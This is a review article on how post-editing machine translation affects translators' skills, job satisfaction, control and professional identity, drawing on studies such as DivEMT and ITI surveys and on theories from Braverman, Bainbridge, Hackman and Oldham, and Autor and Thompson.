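# Deskilling and the erosion of professional identity under automation: evidence from translators and other expert practitioners

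## Post-editing and the meaning of deskilling, professional identity and job satisfaction

Post-editing is the work of correcting a machine's translation instead of translating the source text oneself. Machine translation (MT) is done by software, either a dedicated engine such as DeepL or a general language model such as GPT-5. Professional translators took up post-editing in large numbers about ten years ago, before most other skilled workers had to build their day around a machine's draft. Their experience has become the main test case for the worry that experts who check automated output all day will lose the ability to do the work themselves, and with it some of their sense of what their profession is. Doctors, pilots, programmers, patent lawyers, accountants and loan consultants offer comparisons. The evidence needs careful reading because "deskilling" has more than one meaning and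 researchers measure satisfaction and identity in different ways.

### One sentence, translated and post-edited

In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) had 18 professional translators translate the same short English documents into six languages. For each document and language, one translator worked from the English alone, and two others each corrected a draft from a different machine translation system.

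The Italian translator who saw only the English wrote that waterways could be "un ottimo punto di partenza da cui organizzare una vacanza", an excellent starting point from which to organise a holiday. This version drops "theme", turns "good" into "excellent", and replaces the awkward "base around" with ordinary Italian. A second translator started from a draft by mBART-50, an open-source system, which had "un buon tema per fondare una vacanza". The verb is wrong, because "fondare" means to found, as with a city or a company. The translator changed only "per fondare", to "su cui basare" (on which to base), and the result is correct and close to the English. The third translator started from a worse draft by Google Translate, which opened with "Trasporto fluviale" (river transport), and rewrote most of it, almost as freely as the first had translated. The amount of translating left in post-editing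 depends a good deal on how bad the draft is.

Translating from scratch starts before any drafting. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, interviewed 19 professionals, and seven of them described first reading a text through to learn its technical terms, register and feel. The next step is research. One translator looks up the author and the author's context online. Another, who works from Norwegian into Russian, checks an unfamiliar word in a Norwegian–Norwegian dictionary before opening the bilingual one. Drafting means choosing what to give up when a sentence cannot carry everything. Tone may be lost in a legal document, but a literary translator told the interviewers that style should be kept. Revision then balances several qualities within a sentence. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CHORUS*, list seven things an expert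 checks: accuracy, terminology, fluency, style, fit to the audience, local conventions and formatting.

A post-editor compares each source sentence with the machine's draft, then accepts the draft, repairs it, or translates the sentence again from scratch. Sarti and colleagues allowed translators to delete a draft that would take too long to fix, but asked them not to do so often. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma, 2021), a keystroke study, reports 31 pauses per sentence when people translated from scratch and 12 when they post-edited. Researchers usually take pauses as a sign of mental effort, which would make post-editing much less demanding. But translators may also use those pauses to weigh one wording against another, so the count alone cannot show whether post-editing spares them effort or deprives them of practice.

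Post-editors can end up making the same correction many times in one document. In *APEX-VW*, Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) collected professional post-edits of seven English documents about the "virtual wards" of Britain's National Health Service, which provide hospital care at home. In one document the term occurs 35 times, across 31 sentences, and the MT system translated it as "sala virtual", roughly a virtual hospital room. The linguists wanted "unidad de hospitalización virtual", so they had to correct it repeatedly. In a longer document with 254 mentions, DeepL wrote "sala virtual" 219 times and used rarer variants for the rest, including "distrito virtual", apparently a ward in the electoral sense, so the post-editor also had to find the variants. Someone translating from scratch would have chosen the term once, while researching, and then typed it each time.

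### How the work reaches the translator

The sentence-by-sentence layout comes from the software. Many professionals work in computer-aided translation (CAT) tools such as Trados Studio or memoQ, which cut a document into segments, usually sentences or headings; those in the virtual-ward documents averaged 15.5 words. As the translator confirms each segment, the tool stores it beside its source in a translation memory, a database of earlier human translations that offers matches for similar new sentences. The memory could do little about the virtual wards because it only retrieves whole segments that are identical or nearly so, and a term that recurs in 31 different sentences produces no match. Habits are changing, and all six professionals whom Wang and colleagues interviewed used a general chatbot as their main everyday AI aid and kept CAT tools for projects with an established memory.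 One of them disliked how a chatbot tends to rewrite everything at once, which meant rechecking the whole text.

The ISO (2017) standard for post-editing distinguishes full post-editing, which aims for a text comparable to a human translation, from light post-editing, which aims only for a text readers can understand. The distinction matters for professional identity as well as quality, because light post-editing requires professionals to leave in faults they notice. Sarti and colleagues and Escribe and colleagues both asked for publishable quality, so their findings concern full post-editing.

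Translators commonly charge per source word, and buyers expect a discount on segments that the translation memory already covers, because these should take less work. Post-editing rates apply the same reasoning to machine drafts. The fair discount depends on how much time the draft saves, which varies widely. The Italian translators in *DivEMT* worked at a median of 8.8 words a minute from scratch and 18.6 with a Google draft, so at those speeds they could have accepted about half the usual rate per word without losing hourly income. The Vietnamese translators' medians were 10.2 and 13.0, so they could have accepted a cut of only about a fifth. Sarti and colleagues could not know in advance how useful the drafts would be, and paid the full rate for every word.

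Most translators are freelancers, and many never deal with the end client. Language service companies pass on clients' orders and often decide whether a job goes out as translation or post-editing. One in-house translator told Chechelnitsky and colleagues that the employer sends work to agencies without knowing which freelancers will do it, and that the agencies had recently begun to deliver recognisably AI-generated text. Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2024), in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, argue that translators' dislike of post-editing has less to do with MT itself than with poorly paid jobs that companies impose through online platforms, often as fragments of a text. If they are right, the remedy might be better contracts rather than better MT.

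A 1966 US government report, known as ALPAC, found both raw and post-edited MT inadequate, and US funding for MT collapsed. It did recommend developing computer aids for human translators. Translation memories and the CAT tools built around them became common in the 1990s. In 2016 Google moved its service from statistical to neural MT, which produces much more fluent sentences, and post-editing spread from about then. General language models came into use for translation with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues (2025), in *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life*, point out that CAT tools and then post-editing each set off gloom much like today's. That is a reason not to treat gloom alone as proof of damage, though the earlier complaints may have been justified too.

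### What "deskilling" can mean

Deskilling can mean a person's loss of skill, as in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025), which uses the word for the degradation of skills among medical professionals. Skill decay is a narrower term for the usual mechanism, the decline of an existing ability through lack of practice.

Deskilling can also mean redesigning a job so that it needs less skill. This usage goes back to Harry Braverman, an American writer of the 1970s who criticised the way employers under capitalism divide up work. It survives in studies such as *Upskilling, reskilling and deskilling when using welfare technologies*, on care for older people in Sweden. There, upskilling and reskilling describe working conditions, in particular how a new technology changes carers' tasks, control and judgement.

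A job can be deskilled without the worker losing skill, and the reverse can also happen. A translator who post-edits product manuals all week and translates a novel at weekends has a deskilled job but, very likely, intact skills. Catching the one wrong verb in a page of fluent machine translation is demanding work, and a translator could do it well for years while slowly getting worse at writing such a page. So evidence that companies ask less of translators does not show that translators can do less, nor does evidence that translators can do less show that their jobs demand less.

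In a third case, no skill is lost, but a newcomer who post-edits from the first day may never acquire it. Medical writers call this never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing the term together with deskilling and mis-skilling. Mis-skilling means learning the machine's mistakes as if they were correct, as a trainee would who picked up "sala virtual" from the drafts above. The same source adds that expertise is uneven, and that an experienced doctor can be close to a beginner when faced with a rare presentation. A translator with twenty years' experience whose first pharmaceutical job is a post-editing job is in much the same position.

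Several of the professionals whom Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed argued against using language models, or even ordinary machine translation, while learning to translate. They may well be right, but most of them learned without these tools and have no direct experience of learning with them.

### Measuring ability, satisfaction, control and identity

The direct test of professionals' ability is how well they do the task without the tool. To show skill decay, a researcher must test the same people before and after a period of using the tool, or compare them with a similar group that went without it. People who never acquired the skill have no earlier level to compare against, so never-skilling can be shown only by comparing groups. The from-scratch translations in *DivEMT* measure unaided performance only once, so they cannot show whether years of post-editing had changed it.

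Asking people whether they have lost skill is a poor substitute for measuring it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) reports a survey of lung specialists in ten countries, many of whom expected AI to erode procedural skill. AI was still rare or absent in most of their workplaces, so the survey recorded expectations, and the paper cautions against treating them as evidence that deskilling has occurred. People can misjudge even their own speed. Four of the 18 translators in *DivEMT* rated post-editing as slower than translating, although the logs showed that it was faster for all of them.

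Job satisfaction is how people feel about their job, so their own reports are the evidence for it. Surveys usually measure it with Likert items, which are statements such as "I enjoy my work" that respondents rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and researchers then average the scores. They also separate intrinsic aspects of the job, such as the interest of the task, from extrinsic ones, such as pay and hours. In *Love's labour's found?*, Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026) doubt that a satisfaction score is enough, because people who love translating may go on reporting fulfilment while their conditions get worse. They ask instead about job quality, using seven dimensions from Eurofound, an EU research agency, which include earnings, prospects, work intensity and the use of skills.

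Control at work is how much say a worker has over which tasks to do and how to do them. Sakamoto and colleagues measure it with three Likert items. The answers are hard to interpret for freelancers, because many have a great deal of say over their hours and almost none over whether a job comes with a machine draft. The same questionnaire has a separate scale for "job fit", or how far translators feel that their work uses their skills and knowledge. Of all the survey scales, this one comes closest to measuring deskilling in the second sense, where the job needs less ability, but it doesn't measure whether translators still have that ability.

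Professional identity is a person's sense of who they are through their occupation, its standards and its standing. It is the hardest of these to quantify, and most of what researchers know about it comes from interviews. Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed each translator for about 45 minutes, labelled the transcripts with 63 codes and grouped the codes into themes. Translators' identity showed in the work they refused and in what they felt responsible for. Some established freelancers turned down work that fell below their standards, partly to protect their reputations. A legal translator compared using an AI draft to "boiling something on the stove", which can't be left unattended, because the translator remains responsible for the result. Interviews like these can show what translators care about, but not reliably how many share those concerns. The study recruited participants through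 the first author's own network and social media posts, and people with strong feelings about their craft are probably the most willing to talk about it.

### Older machines in newer studies

Most studies of post-editing tested systems older than those now in use. The drafts in *DivEMT* date from 2021. As late as April 2026, Al-wagieh and Shormani (2026), in *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context*, reported on 30 professional translators who had post-edited ChatGPT-4 translations of literary texts, using a model from 2023. Some recent studies used newer systems. Wang and colleagues compared their tool with GPT-5.3, and Escribe and colleagues generated all their drafts in April 2026.

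The lag matters most for findings about time savings, the number of corrections and irritation at the machine, which date quickly because they depend on the quality of the draft. In *DivEMT*, translators who noticed more bad mistranslations saw less benefit in post-editing, and those who saw less benefit enjoyed it less, so better systems may well have made the work more pleasant. Findings about control, fragmented texts and imposed jobs should last longer because they depend on how companies behave.

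Better machine translation probably makes deskilling worse. In 2021, translators left about a quarter of Google's Dutch and Italian sentences unchanged, compared with about 3% of the Ukrainian and Vietnamese ones. As the share of unchanged sentences rises, post-editors write less and approve more. The remaining errors also become easier to miss because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Older experiments may therefore overstate how annoying post-editing is and understate its risk to translators' skills.

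It is unclear how far the shift has gone. The two virtual-ward documents that GPT-5 drafted still received between 34 and 40 edits per hundred words, compared with about ten for the DeepL document and six for the ModernMT document. But one linguist edited the DeepL and ModernMT documents and another edited all the rest, so the gap may reflect the linguists' habits as much as the quality of the machine translations.

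## Theories of how automation changes skill, satisfaction and identity

After five years of post-editing, a translator may earn less, enjoy the work less and translate worse unaided. Sociologists, psychologists and economists attribute outcomes like these to different causes, including how managers divide up work, lack of practice, the make-up of the job and the price of expertise. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a better contract will not restore a skill that has faded from disuse. Most of the theories predate modern MT and were developed to explain the work of machinists, plant operators and office clerks, so applying them to post-editing takes some care.

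### Who decides how the work is done

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman blamed managers for deskilling. Skilled workers both plan their work and carry it out, and Braverman argued that employers profit by separating the planning, which he called "conception", from the "execution". Once managers do the planning, they can split the remaining work into simple steps and hire cheaper people for most of them. Braverman took the point about cheaper labor from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage, who saw that an employer who gives a craftsman a whole job pays the craftsman's rate for even its easiest parts.

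Braverman's main example was Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". Taylor had worked in a machine shop before becoming a boss there, so he knew that the machinists deliberately produced about a third of what they could. They held back because employers tended to cut the rate per piece whenever output rose, and Taylor admitted that in their place he would have held back too. It took him three years of fines, dismissals and halved rates to make them produce more. He estimated that the men together knew ten times as much as he did. Braverman concluded from the episode that orders and discipline don't give managers control while workers know more about the job than they do, so managers had to acquire that knowledge and then dictate each step.

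Taylor's best-known story shows what employers stood to gain. By his own figures, he got a labourer at Bethlehem Steel to load 47 tons of pig iron a day instead of 12½ and raised the man's daily pay from $1.15 to $1.85, so the wage cost of a ton fell from roughly nine cents to four.

Applied to post-editing, the theory predicts that companies will take over decisions translators used to make, such as which MT system to use, how good the text has to be and how long it should take. It also predicts that companies will turn any gain in speed into a lower rate per word, and eventually hire less qualified people. Translators are less able to resist than Taylor's machinists, who could hide how fast they were able to work. Translation platforms record translators' speed, and some companies use such records to decide who gets the next job. Developers also didn't need time studies to extract translators'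 knowledge, because they could train MT on translations that professionals had already produced. Moorkens and colleagues add that platforms collect ever more data from translators to improve the automation, and increasingly use software to allocate and evaluate jobs.

Translators had worked segment by segment for years, but usually on a whole text and in order. Large companies then began to cut the work into smaller pieces and define and monitor each step, especially on platforms, in projects with many collaborators, and in multimedia work with almost no turnaround time. Moorkens (2020), in *A tiny cog in a large machine*, calls this digital Taylorism.

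Digital Taylorism does not require machine translation (MT). A subtitling platform can split a film among people who translate from scratch, while a literary translator can choose to run a chapter through DeepL and still be responsible for the whole book and set their own hours. On Braverman's account, the subtitler is deskilled and the literary translator mostly isn't. It would count against the theory if translators who chose MT fared as badly as those whose companies imposed it, or if translators kept as much control over their work after their companies adopted MT. Researchers can check both with surveys that measure control at work.

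Critics of Braverman object that control is only a means to profit, and that some employers do better by giving skilled workers more autonomy. A company that sells translations of contracts or drug leaflets has reason to do so, because errors in these texts can cause serious harm. Braverman also chose not to write about how workers felt, so he makes no direct prediction about satisfaction or identity. His theory explains how jobs come to require less skill, rather than how workers lose skills they already have.

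### Supervising without practice

The classic account of how skills fade under automation is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) explains that an irony in this sense is a solution that makes the problem worse. Engineers automate a process because people make mistakes, then leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Usually the operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails.

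Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and they get that skill by running the process themselves. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator may no longer be experienced after years of monitoring. Mental skills deteriorate too, because people retrieve knowledge quickly only if they use it often. Doing the easy parts of a job also keeps operators familiar with it, so they are less prepared for the hard parts when the easy ones are automated. Something similar happened at an accounting firm, where staff relied on software until they could no longer do its work themselves.

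Bainbridge made two further points that apply to translators. The first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they learned by doing the job by hand, but their successors won't have learned it that way. Doctors named this problem "never-skilling" decades later. The most reliable systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. This is another reason to expect better MT to do more harm to skill.

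Post-editing involves more hands-on work than plant supervision. An operator may go weeks without touching the controls, while the translators in *DivEMT* changed most of Google's sentences. They still practised much of their craft, especially reading the source closely and comparing two texts, but they did less of the research that comes before a draft and less writing from scratch. The theory therefore predicts that research and drafting skills will decay first. The main question is whether the ability to catch errors will follow, which depends on how much it relies on being able to draft. Someone out of the habit of writing good sentences may still see that a machine's sentence is wrong, without seeing that a much better one was available.

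If translators who had post-edited almost exclusively for years still translated as well unaided as similar colleagues who had not, that would be strong evidence against Bainbridge's theory that skills fade through disuse. Missed errors during post-editing are weak evidence for it, because they can have another cause. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) reviews explanations of skill loss among doctors and separates fading through disuse from distorted judgement, as when a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis because the machine suggests a wrong one. This distortion, called automation bias, can affect an expert on the first day with a new tool. Distinguishing it from lost skill requires testing people without the tool.

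Germenis adds that a skill can remain intact but no longer be enough, for instance when medicine changes the disease categories a doctor learned. Something similar may be happening to post-editors. Experience in spotting the clumsy errors of older systems, like the "fondare" of mBART-50, may not help them much in finding mistakes in a language model's smooth prose.

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, extends Bainbridge's argument from the single operator to the whole profession. A firm that replaces its juniors with AI keeps all of the saving, but the resulting shortage of experts in fifteen years' time affects every firm that hires from the same pool. Lovett compares this to herders overgrazing a shared pasture. Lovett treats the gap between assisted and unaided performance as already measured, and the shortage of experts as a prediction that could turn out wrong.

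Lovett sets three conditions for the prediction: AI must take over the tasks beginners learn from, the learning must be hard to get outside work, and employers must share a pool of experts. Translation seems to meet the first and does meet the third, since language service companies draw on the same freelancers. The second is doubtful, because universities can teach people to translate from scratch whatever the market does. Lovett also assumes that AI output will keep needing expert checks. If MT stopped needing them, there would be no shortage of checkers, but translators would lose that work.

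### What a satisfying job contains

Skill decay and loss of control don't explain much about whether people enjoy their work. In the 1970s the American psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that enjoyment depends on five features of the job. Skill variety is how many different abilities the job uses. Task identity, which is unrelated to professional identity, is whether the worker completes a whole, recognisable piece of work. Task significance is how much the work matters to other people. Autonomy is roughly what earlier pages called control at work, and feedback is how clearly the work itself shows workers how well they are doing. Hackman and Oldham thought that the first three make work meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for it, and feedback lets them know the results.

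Workers rate each feature from 1 to 7, and a formula combines the ratings:

motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

The scores below are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Feature | Translating | Post-editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill variety | 6 | 3 |
| Task identity | 6 | 2 |
| Task significance | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 3 |
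| Feedback | 4 | 3 |
| Motivating potential | 136 | 30 |

For translating, the scores for variety, task identity and significance average 5.67, and 5.67 × 6 × 4 is 136. For post-editing they average 3.33, and 3.33 × 3 × 3 is 30. Significance stays the same because readers need the text just as much either way. Variety falls because post-editing involves less research and drafting, and task identity falls because this imaginary post-editor works on fragments.

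On these numbers, post-editing has less than a quarter of the motivating potential of translating, but much of that gap comes from multiplying the scores. Later meta-analyses found that simply adding the five scores predicts satisfaction about as well, and the totals here are 27 for translating and 16 for post-editing. The choice of formula also affects what a company should do. Raising the post-editor's autonomy from 3 to 6 would double the original score from 30 to 60, but it would add only three points to the simple sum, the same as an equal gain in variety. The model therefore gives good reason to expect fragmented, closely controlled post-editing to be unpleasant, but weaker reason to think that autonomy matters more than everything else.

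Moorkens and colleagues similarly write that platform jobs leave workers' needs for meaning, challenge and responsibility unmet. The model implies that a translator who post-edits a whole document and can edit freely should be nearly as content as one who translates it. It would look wrong if translators rated their post-editing highly on all five features and still disliked it, or if their dissatisfaction varied with pay, which is not among the five. Surveys can mislead here because the same person usually rates the job and reports the satisfaction, so a translator who is unhappy for some other reason may give low ratings throughout.

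### Expert and inexpert tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) examines pay, starting with two clerical jobs that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks' hourly wages rose by 39% after inflation, while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13%, and their numbers rose by 175%. Software had taken over routine tasks in both jobs, so the amount of automation cannot explain why the two jobs diverged.

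Their explanation rests on two assumptions. The first is that tasks differ in the expertise they require, and anyone able to do a harder task can also do the easier ones. The second is that everyone who holds a job must be able to do all of its tasks that have not been automated. If software automates the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. This happened to accounting clerks, who lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. If software automates the hardest tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and the newcomers push wages down. This happened to inventory clerks, who lost pricing and record-keeping and kept counting and stocking.

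To test this on 303 US occupations, Autor and Thompson scored the words in official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018, which gave them a measure of expertise that did not depend on anyone's opinion of a job. A word signals expertise if it is rare and appears mostly in one field, as "elasticity" does in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears across many fields, so it signals little. Autor and Thompson then identified which tasks each occupation had lost or gained.

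An increase of a tenth of a standard deviation in an occupation's expertise over a decade was associated with about 1.8% higher wages and about 5% lower employment. This fits the theory's prediction that wages and employment move in opposite directions. But changes in expertise accounted for only about 4% of the variation in wage growth that other factors left unexplained, so the theory is a poor guide to what will happen to any one profession. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI (2026)* reports similar evidence from Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries, which found that, in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

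Post-editing probably removes the expert part of the job for some translators and the inexpert part for others. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson point out that proofreading is an inexpert task for a professor but an expert one for an editorial assistant. They expect AI to raise senior programmers' pay by writing their routine code, and to lower entry-level pay because writing code was what juniors had to offer. By the same reasoning, a patent translator with twenty years' experience in chemistry loses mainly typing to the machine and keeps the difficult decisions, while a newcomer who translates hotel websites loses the work clients were paying for. The theory would then predict higher pay for fewer specialists, and lower pay and more competition for everyone else.

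Correcting a machine's translation properly takes someone who could have produced a decent one, so post-editing may require almost as much expertise as translating. But a buyer who can't read the target language cannot easily tell a careful post-editor from a careless one, and may hire whoever charges less. Pay would then fall as though the job had become easier, and the quality of the translations would fall too.

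The assumption that a job is a bundle of tasks is also less safe for translators than for clerks. A company can send terminology to one person, post-editing to another and the final check to a third, as Braverman would expect. Autor and Thompson's model also assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. Contrary to the model's predictions, employment collapsed in four occupations, including telephone operators. Autor and Thompson suggest that automation, probably along with foreign trade, explains these cases.

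Data on translators' pay and numbers should therefore help show which tasks MT has taken. If pay fell while the number of translators grew, that would mean MT has taken expert tasks. If pay rose while the number fell, it would mean MT has taken inexpert ones. If both fell, the likelier explanation would be lower demand for translators, and the theory would be of little help.

### The task that marks out a translator

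A translator could earn well, control the work and keep every skill, and still feel diminished by correcting machine translations. Psychologists explain this with theories of identity threat, which build on the social identity theory that Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. According to that theory, people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, and want those groups to be distinctive and well regarded. In 2011 Jennifer Petriglieri, who studies organisations, defined an identity threat as an experience that a person takes as a sign of possible harm to an identity's value, its meaning or their ability to live it out.

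The tool that most threatens a profession should be one that takes over the task by which its members recognise one another. Invoicing software does not threaten a translator's sense of self, however many hours it saves. Translation memory removes a great deal of typing, but it only offers sentences that other translators wrote. Machine translation produces the translation itself, which is the work that defines the profession. Loan consultants at a bank faced something comparable when software took over the lending decision.

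The theory therefore predicts that distress depends more on which task the machine takes over than on how much time it saves or what the job pays. Translators who identify most strongly with writing should mind post-editing more than those who see themselves chiefly as guarantors of accuracy. The legal translator who compared an AI draft to a pot on the stove roughly fits the latter group.

Petriglieri also described how some people respond to such threats by defending the identity, for example by disparaging whatever threatens it, while others change what it means to them, care less about it or give it up. Defensive responses make translators' opinions of MT harder to interpret, because a translator who insists that machines will never grasp nuance may be making a sound professional judgement, defending a threatened identity, or both.

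The theory is also hard to refute, because almost any interview will fit it if contempt for machine translation and enthusiasm for a new role as "language consultant" both count as responses to threat. A fair test would measure how strongly people identify with translating before machine translation is introduced, and check whether that predicts their reactions. If it didn't, and unhappiness followed poor pay and imposed jobs instead, Braverman would have the better explanation.

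### Less drudgery and more judgement

Many people instead expect machines to take over the dull parts of expert work and leave experts more time for judgement. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) apply this view to orthopaedic surgeons in *From de-skilling to up-skilling*. They argue that AI currently only makes suggestions, and that doctors practise their reasoning by having to confirm or override them. In their view, deskilling becomes a real concern only once a machine does a task alone. Even then, they expect doctors to develop higher-level skills, as mathematicians did when calculators freed them from arithmetic.

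Some of the evidence is stronger than the rest. In one study, trainee radiologists who scored lung disease on X-rays with an AI tool made fewer errors and agreed with one another 22% more. But they were using the tool when they were assessed, so the result doesn't show what they learned. A trial with 238 doctors tested two AI systems that write up consultations. Only one reduced the time doctors spent on notes, by 9.5%, but measures related to burnout improved with both.

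The notes trial supports the optimists. Identity theory would have predicted much the same result, since few doctors think paperwork is what makes them doctors. Translators also have tedious work, such as repeatedly typing the Spanish for "virtual ward". A tool that filled in the term and left the rest of the sentence to the translator would fit the optimists' view well. Post-editing did nearly the reverse, because the machine wrote the sentences while the linguists handled the term.

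The calculator is also an imperfect precedent for machine translation, because nobody has to check its answers and children still learn arithmetic before they depend on it. A machine translation has to be checked by someone with the skill that the machine has replaced.

Still, one version of the optimistic prediction avoids these problems. Much of any text consists of sentences with one obvious translation, and drafting those teaches an experienced translator little. If the machine drafts them well, the translator can spend the time saved on the sentences that call for a choice. Whether this happens depends on how the translator is paid. With a discount per word, most of the saving goes to the client, and the translator has to hurry through the hard sentences as well. With hourly pay, or the full rate per word that Sarti and colleagues paid, the translator can keep the time. Keystroke records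 could test this prediction, which is right if post-editors pause less over easy sentences but as long as before over hard ones.

Bainbridge would reply that translating easy sentences is also practice, which seems hard to deny for beginners. Oettl and colleagues themselves consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling. Their optimism is mostly about doctors who learned before the machines were introduced.

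## Surveys of translators and writers on satisfaction, control and pay

A questionnaire can test several of these theories at once, because the same translators can report how much they post-edit, how much say they have over their work, whether it uses their skills and whether the pay is fair. Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues (2025), in *Translators’ Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025*, put such questions to members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a British professional association, in August and September 2024. They invited all 2,762 members, and 495 people responded. They analysed responses from 381 freelancers, excluding incomplete answers, 12 in-house translators and 17 people who were not members. The freelancers averaged 54 years of age and 20 years in the profession. About three-quarters were women, and 70% worked in the UK.

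### Fairly satisfied, with little control

Scores run from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. The benchmark for the general scales was a 2019 study of 3,427 academics at nine British universities.

| Scale | Translators | UK academics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control at work | 2.91 | 3.45 |
| General wellbeing | 3.52 | 3.44 |
| Relations with those who provide the work | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Balance of home and work | 3.76 | 3.55 |
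| Absence of stress | 3.35 | 3.11 |
| Working environment | 4.09 | 3.61 |
| Overall quality of working life | 3.58 | 3.43 |

Translators scored higher than academics on everything except control at work, where they scored half a point lower. This seems odd for people who work from home and set their own hours, but Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that freelancers have too little power to take part in decisions about how their work is arranged. The comparison is rough, because the academics were employees and answered before the pandemic, but the translators' score of 2.91 for control is below neutral in any case.

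A second set of scales, written for translators, has no benchmark for comparison. Overall satisfaction as a translator averaged 3.30, and job fit, the feeling that the work uses one's skills and knowledge, averaged 3.67. Career success and sustainability averaged 2.85, and the usefulness of MT averaged 2.80. The statement about fair pay averaged 2.64; just over a quarter of respondents agreed with it and about half disagreed.

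Post-editing made up 23.5% of the average respondent's work, and 18% of respondents spent more than half their time on it. The statement "I enjoy doing post-editing work" averaged 2.36, among the lowest scores in the survey, and willingness to take such work averaged 2.63. A third of respondents did no post-editing, so the enjoyment score probably includes people who had given it up or never tried it.

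The most established translators were the least willing to do post-editing. Fellows, the institute's highest grade, scored 1.97 on willingness, compared with 2.56 for ordinary qualified members, 2.85 for associates and 3.00 for affiliates. Willingness began to decline after about ten years in the profession, and specialists in the humanities scored lower than those in the sciences (2.50 against 2.88). Identity theory predicts roughly this pattern, since Fellows have the most invested in being translators. But Fellows probably also have better-paid work available, and people who joined after 2016 encountered post-editing from the start, so they never had to give up an older way of working.

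### What falls as post-editing rises

Sakamoto and colleagues then found that seven scores fell as the share of post-editing in a translator's work rose. From the strongest association to the weakest, these were job fit, relations with work providers, control at work, overall quality of working life, professional network, general wellbeing and the perceived fairness of pay.

The researchers report these results twice, and the two versions differ. The summary lists overall satisfaction as a translator where the body lists overall quality of working life. The scores that rise with post-editing in the summary are willingness to take post-editing work and enjoyment of it, while in the body they are a positive attitude to translation technology and the perceived usefulness of MT. All four associations may be real, and a separate analysis in the body does find that translators who did more post-editing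 were more willing to do it.

In both versions, translators who post-edit more are better disposed towards the machine or the task, but feel that the job uses fewer of their skills. This combination fits Hackman and Oldham's model, in which a job that calls on fewer skills is less satisfying, whatever the worker thinks of the tools. Simple hostility to machines would not produce it. The results also fit Braverman's prediction that workers lose control as companies reorganise the work, although the survey cannot show which came first.

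Sakamoto and colleagues rank their correlations, which measure how closely two scores move together on a scale from −1 to 1, but don't report how large they are. With 381 respondents, a correlation of about 0.1 is enough to pass the usual test of significance, but it would account for only 1% of the variation between translators. So job fit may drop steeply as post-editing grows, or hardly at all.

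The other weakness is that the correlations compare only two measures at a time. A translator who has lost good clients may take post-editing because little other work is available. Losing those clients would then explain both the post-editing and the gloom, and post-editing itself might do no harm.

In *Measuring translators’ quality of working life and their career motivation* (2024), Sakamoto's team planned to use structural equation modelling, in which researchers draw a diagram of which factors influence which and test how well it fits the data. The 2025 analysis only compares groups and pairs of measures. A full model could have held the type of client constant while varying the share of post-editing. It would still have been hard to tell whether post-editing leads to dissatisfaction or the reverse, because the answers were collected only once and models with either direction of cause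 may fit such data equally well.

The team's recommendations go further than its results support. The team tells companies that current post-editing practices are lowering translators' opinion of MT and their motivation to stay in the profession. In its data, however, more post-editing was associated with a higher opinion of MT, and neither willingness to post-edit nor enjoyment of it was significantly related to plans to stay.

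### Pay and bargaining power

Moorkens and colleagues argued that translators dislike the terms on which companies impose post-editing more than they dislike machine translation itself. If so, dissatisfaction should be concentrated among translators with little bargaining power, and those who can negotiate should be fairly content.

Penet and colleagues surveyed members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting and the Chartered Institute of Linguists in October 2023 and analysed responses from 216 freelance translators living in the UK. Of these, 57% were dissatisfied with their income and 27% were satisfied. Most felt they had little power to negotiate higher rates (60%) or none (22%). Asked about working conditions in general, 40% reported little or no control, and 72% thought conditions had got worse.

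Respondents who were unhappy with their income explained why in their own words. Of 71 such answers, 33 blamed a shrinking market and 15 blamed the practices of language service companies, including pressure on prices. Only five answers to the question about income mentioned technology. Automation may still be a cause of the market decline that respondents described, since translators rarely learn why their orders dry up. One respondent attributed a collapse in workload to neural MT.

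Translators who work for direct clients avoid a translation company's margin and can discuss terms with the person who needs the text. In the ITI survey, respondents got an average of 36% of their work this way. Those with a larger share scored higher on control at work, relations with work providers, career success, professional network and overall satisfaction, and were more likely to think their pay was fair.

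Four of the seven measures that fall as post-editing rises therefore improve as direct clients increase: control, relations with work providers, professional network and fairness of pay. This supports the bargaining explanation for those four. Job fit has the strongest negative link with post-editing but does not improve with direct clients, so having more of them seems to do little for the feeling that the work uses one's skills. Respondents outside the UK scored higher than those in it on control (3.08 against 2.84) and fair pay (2.81 against 2.56), as one would expect if the local market largely determines how the job feels.

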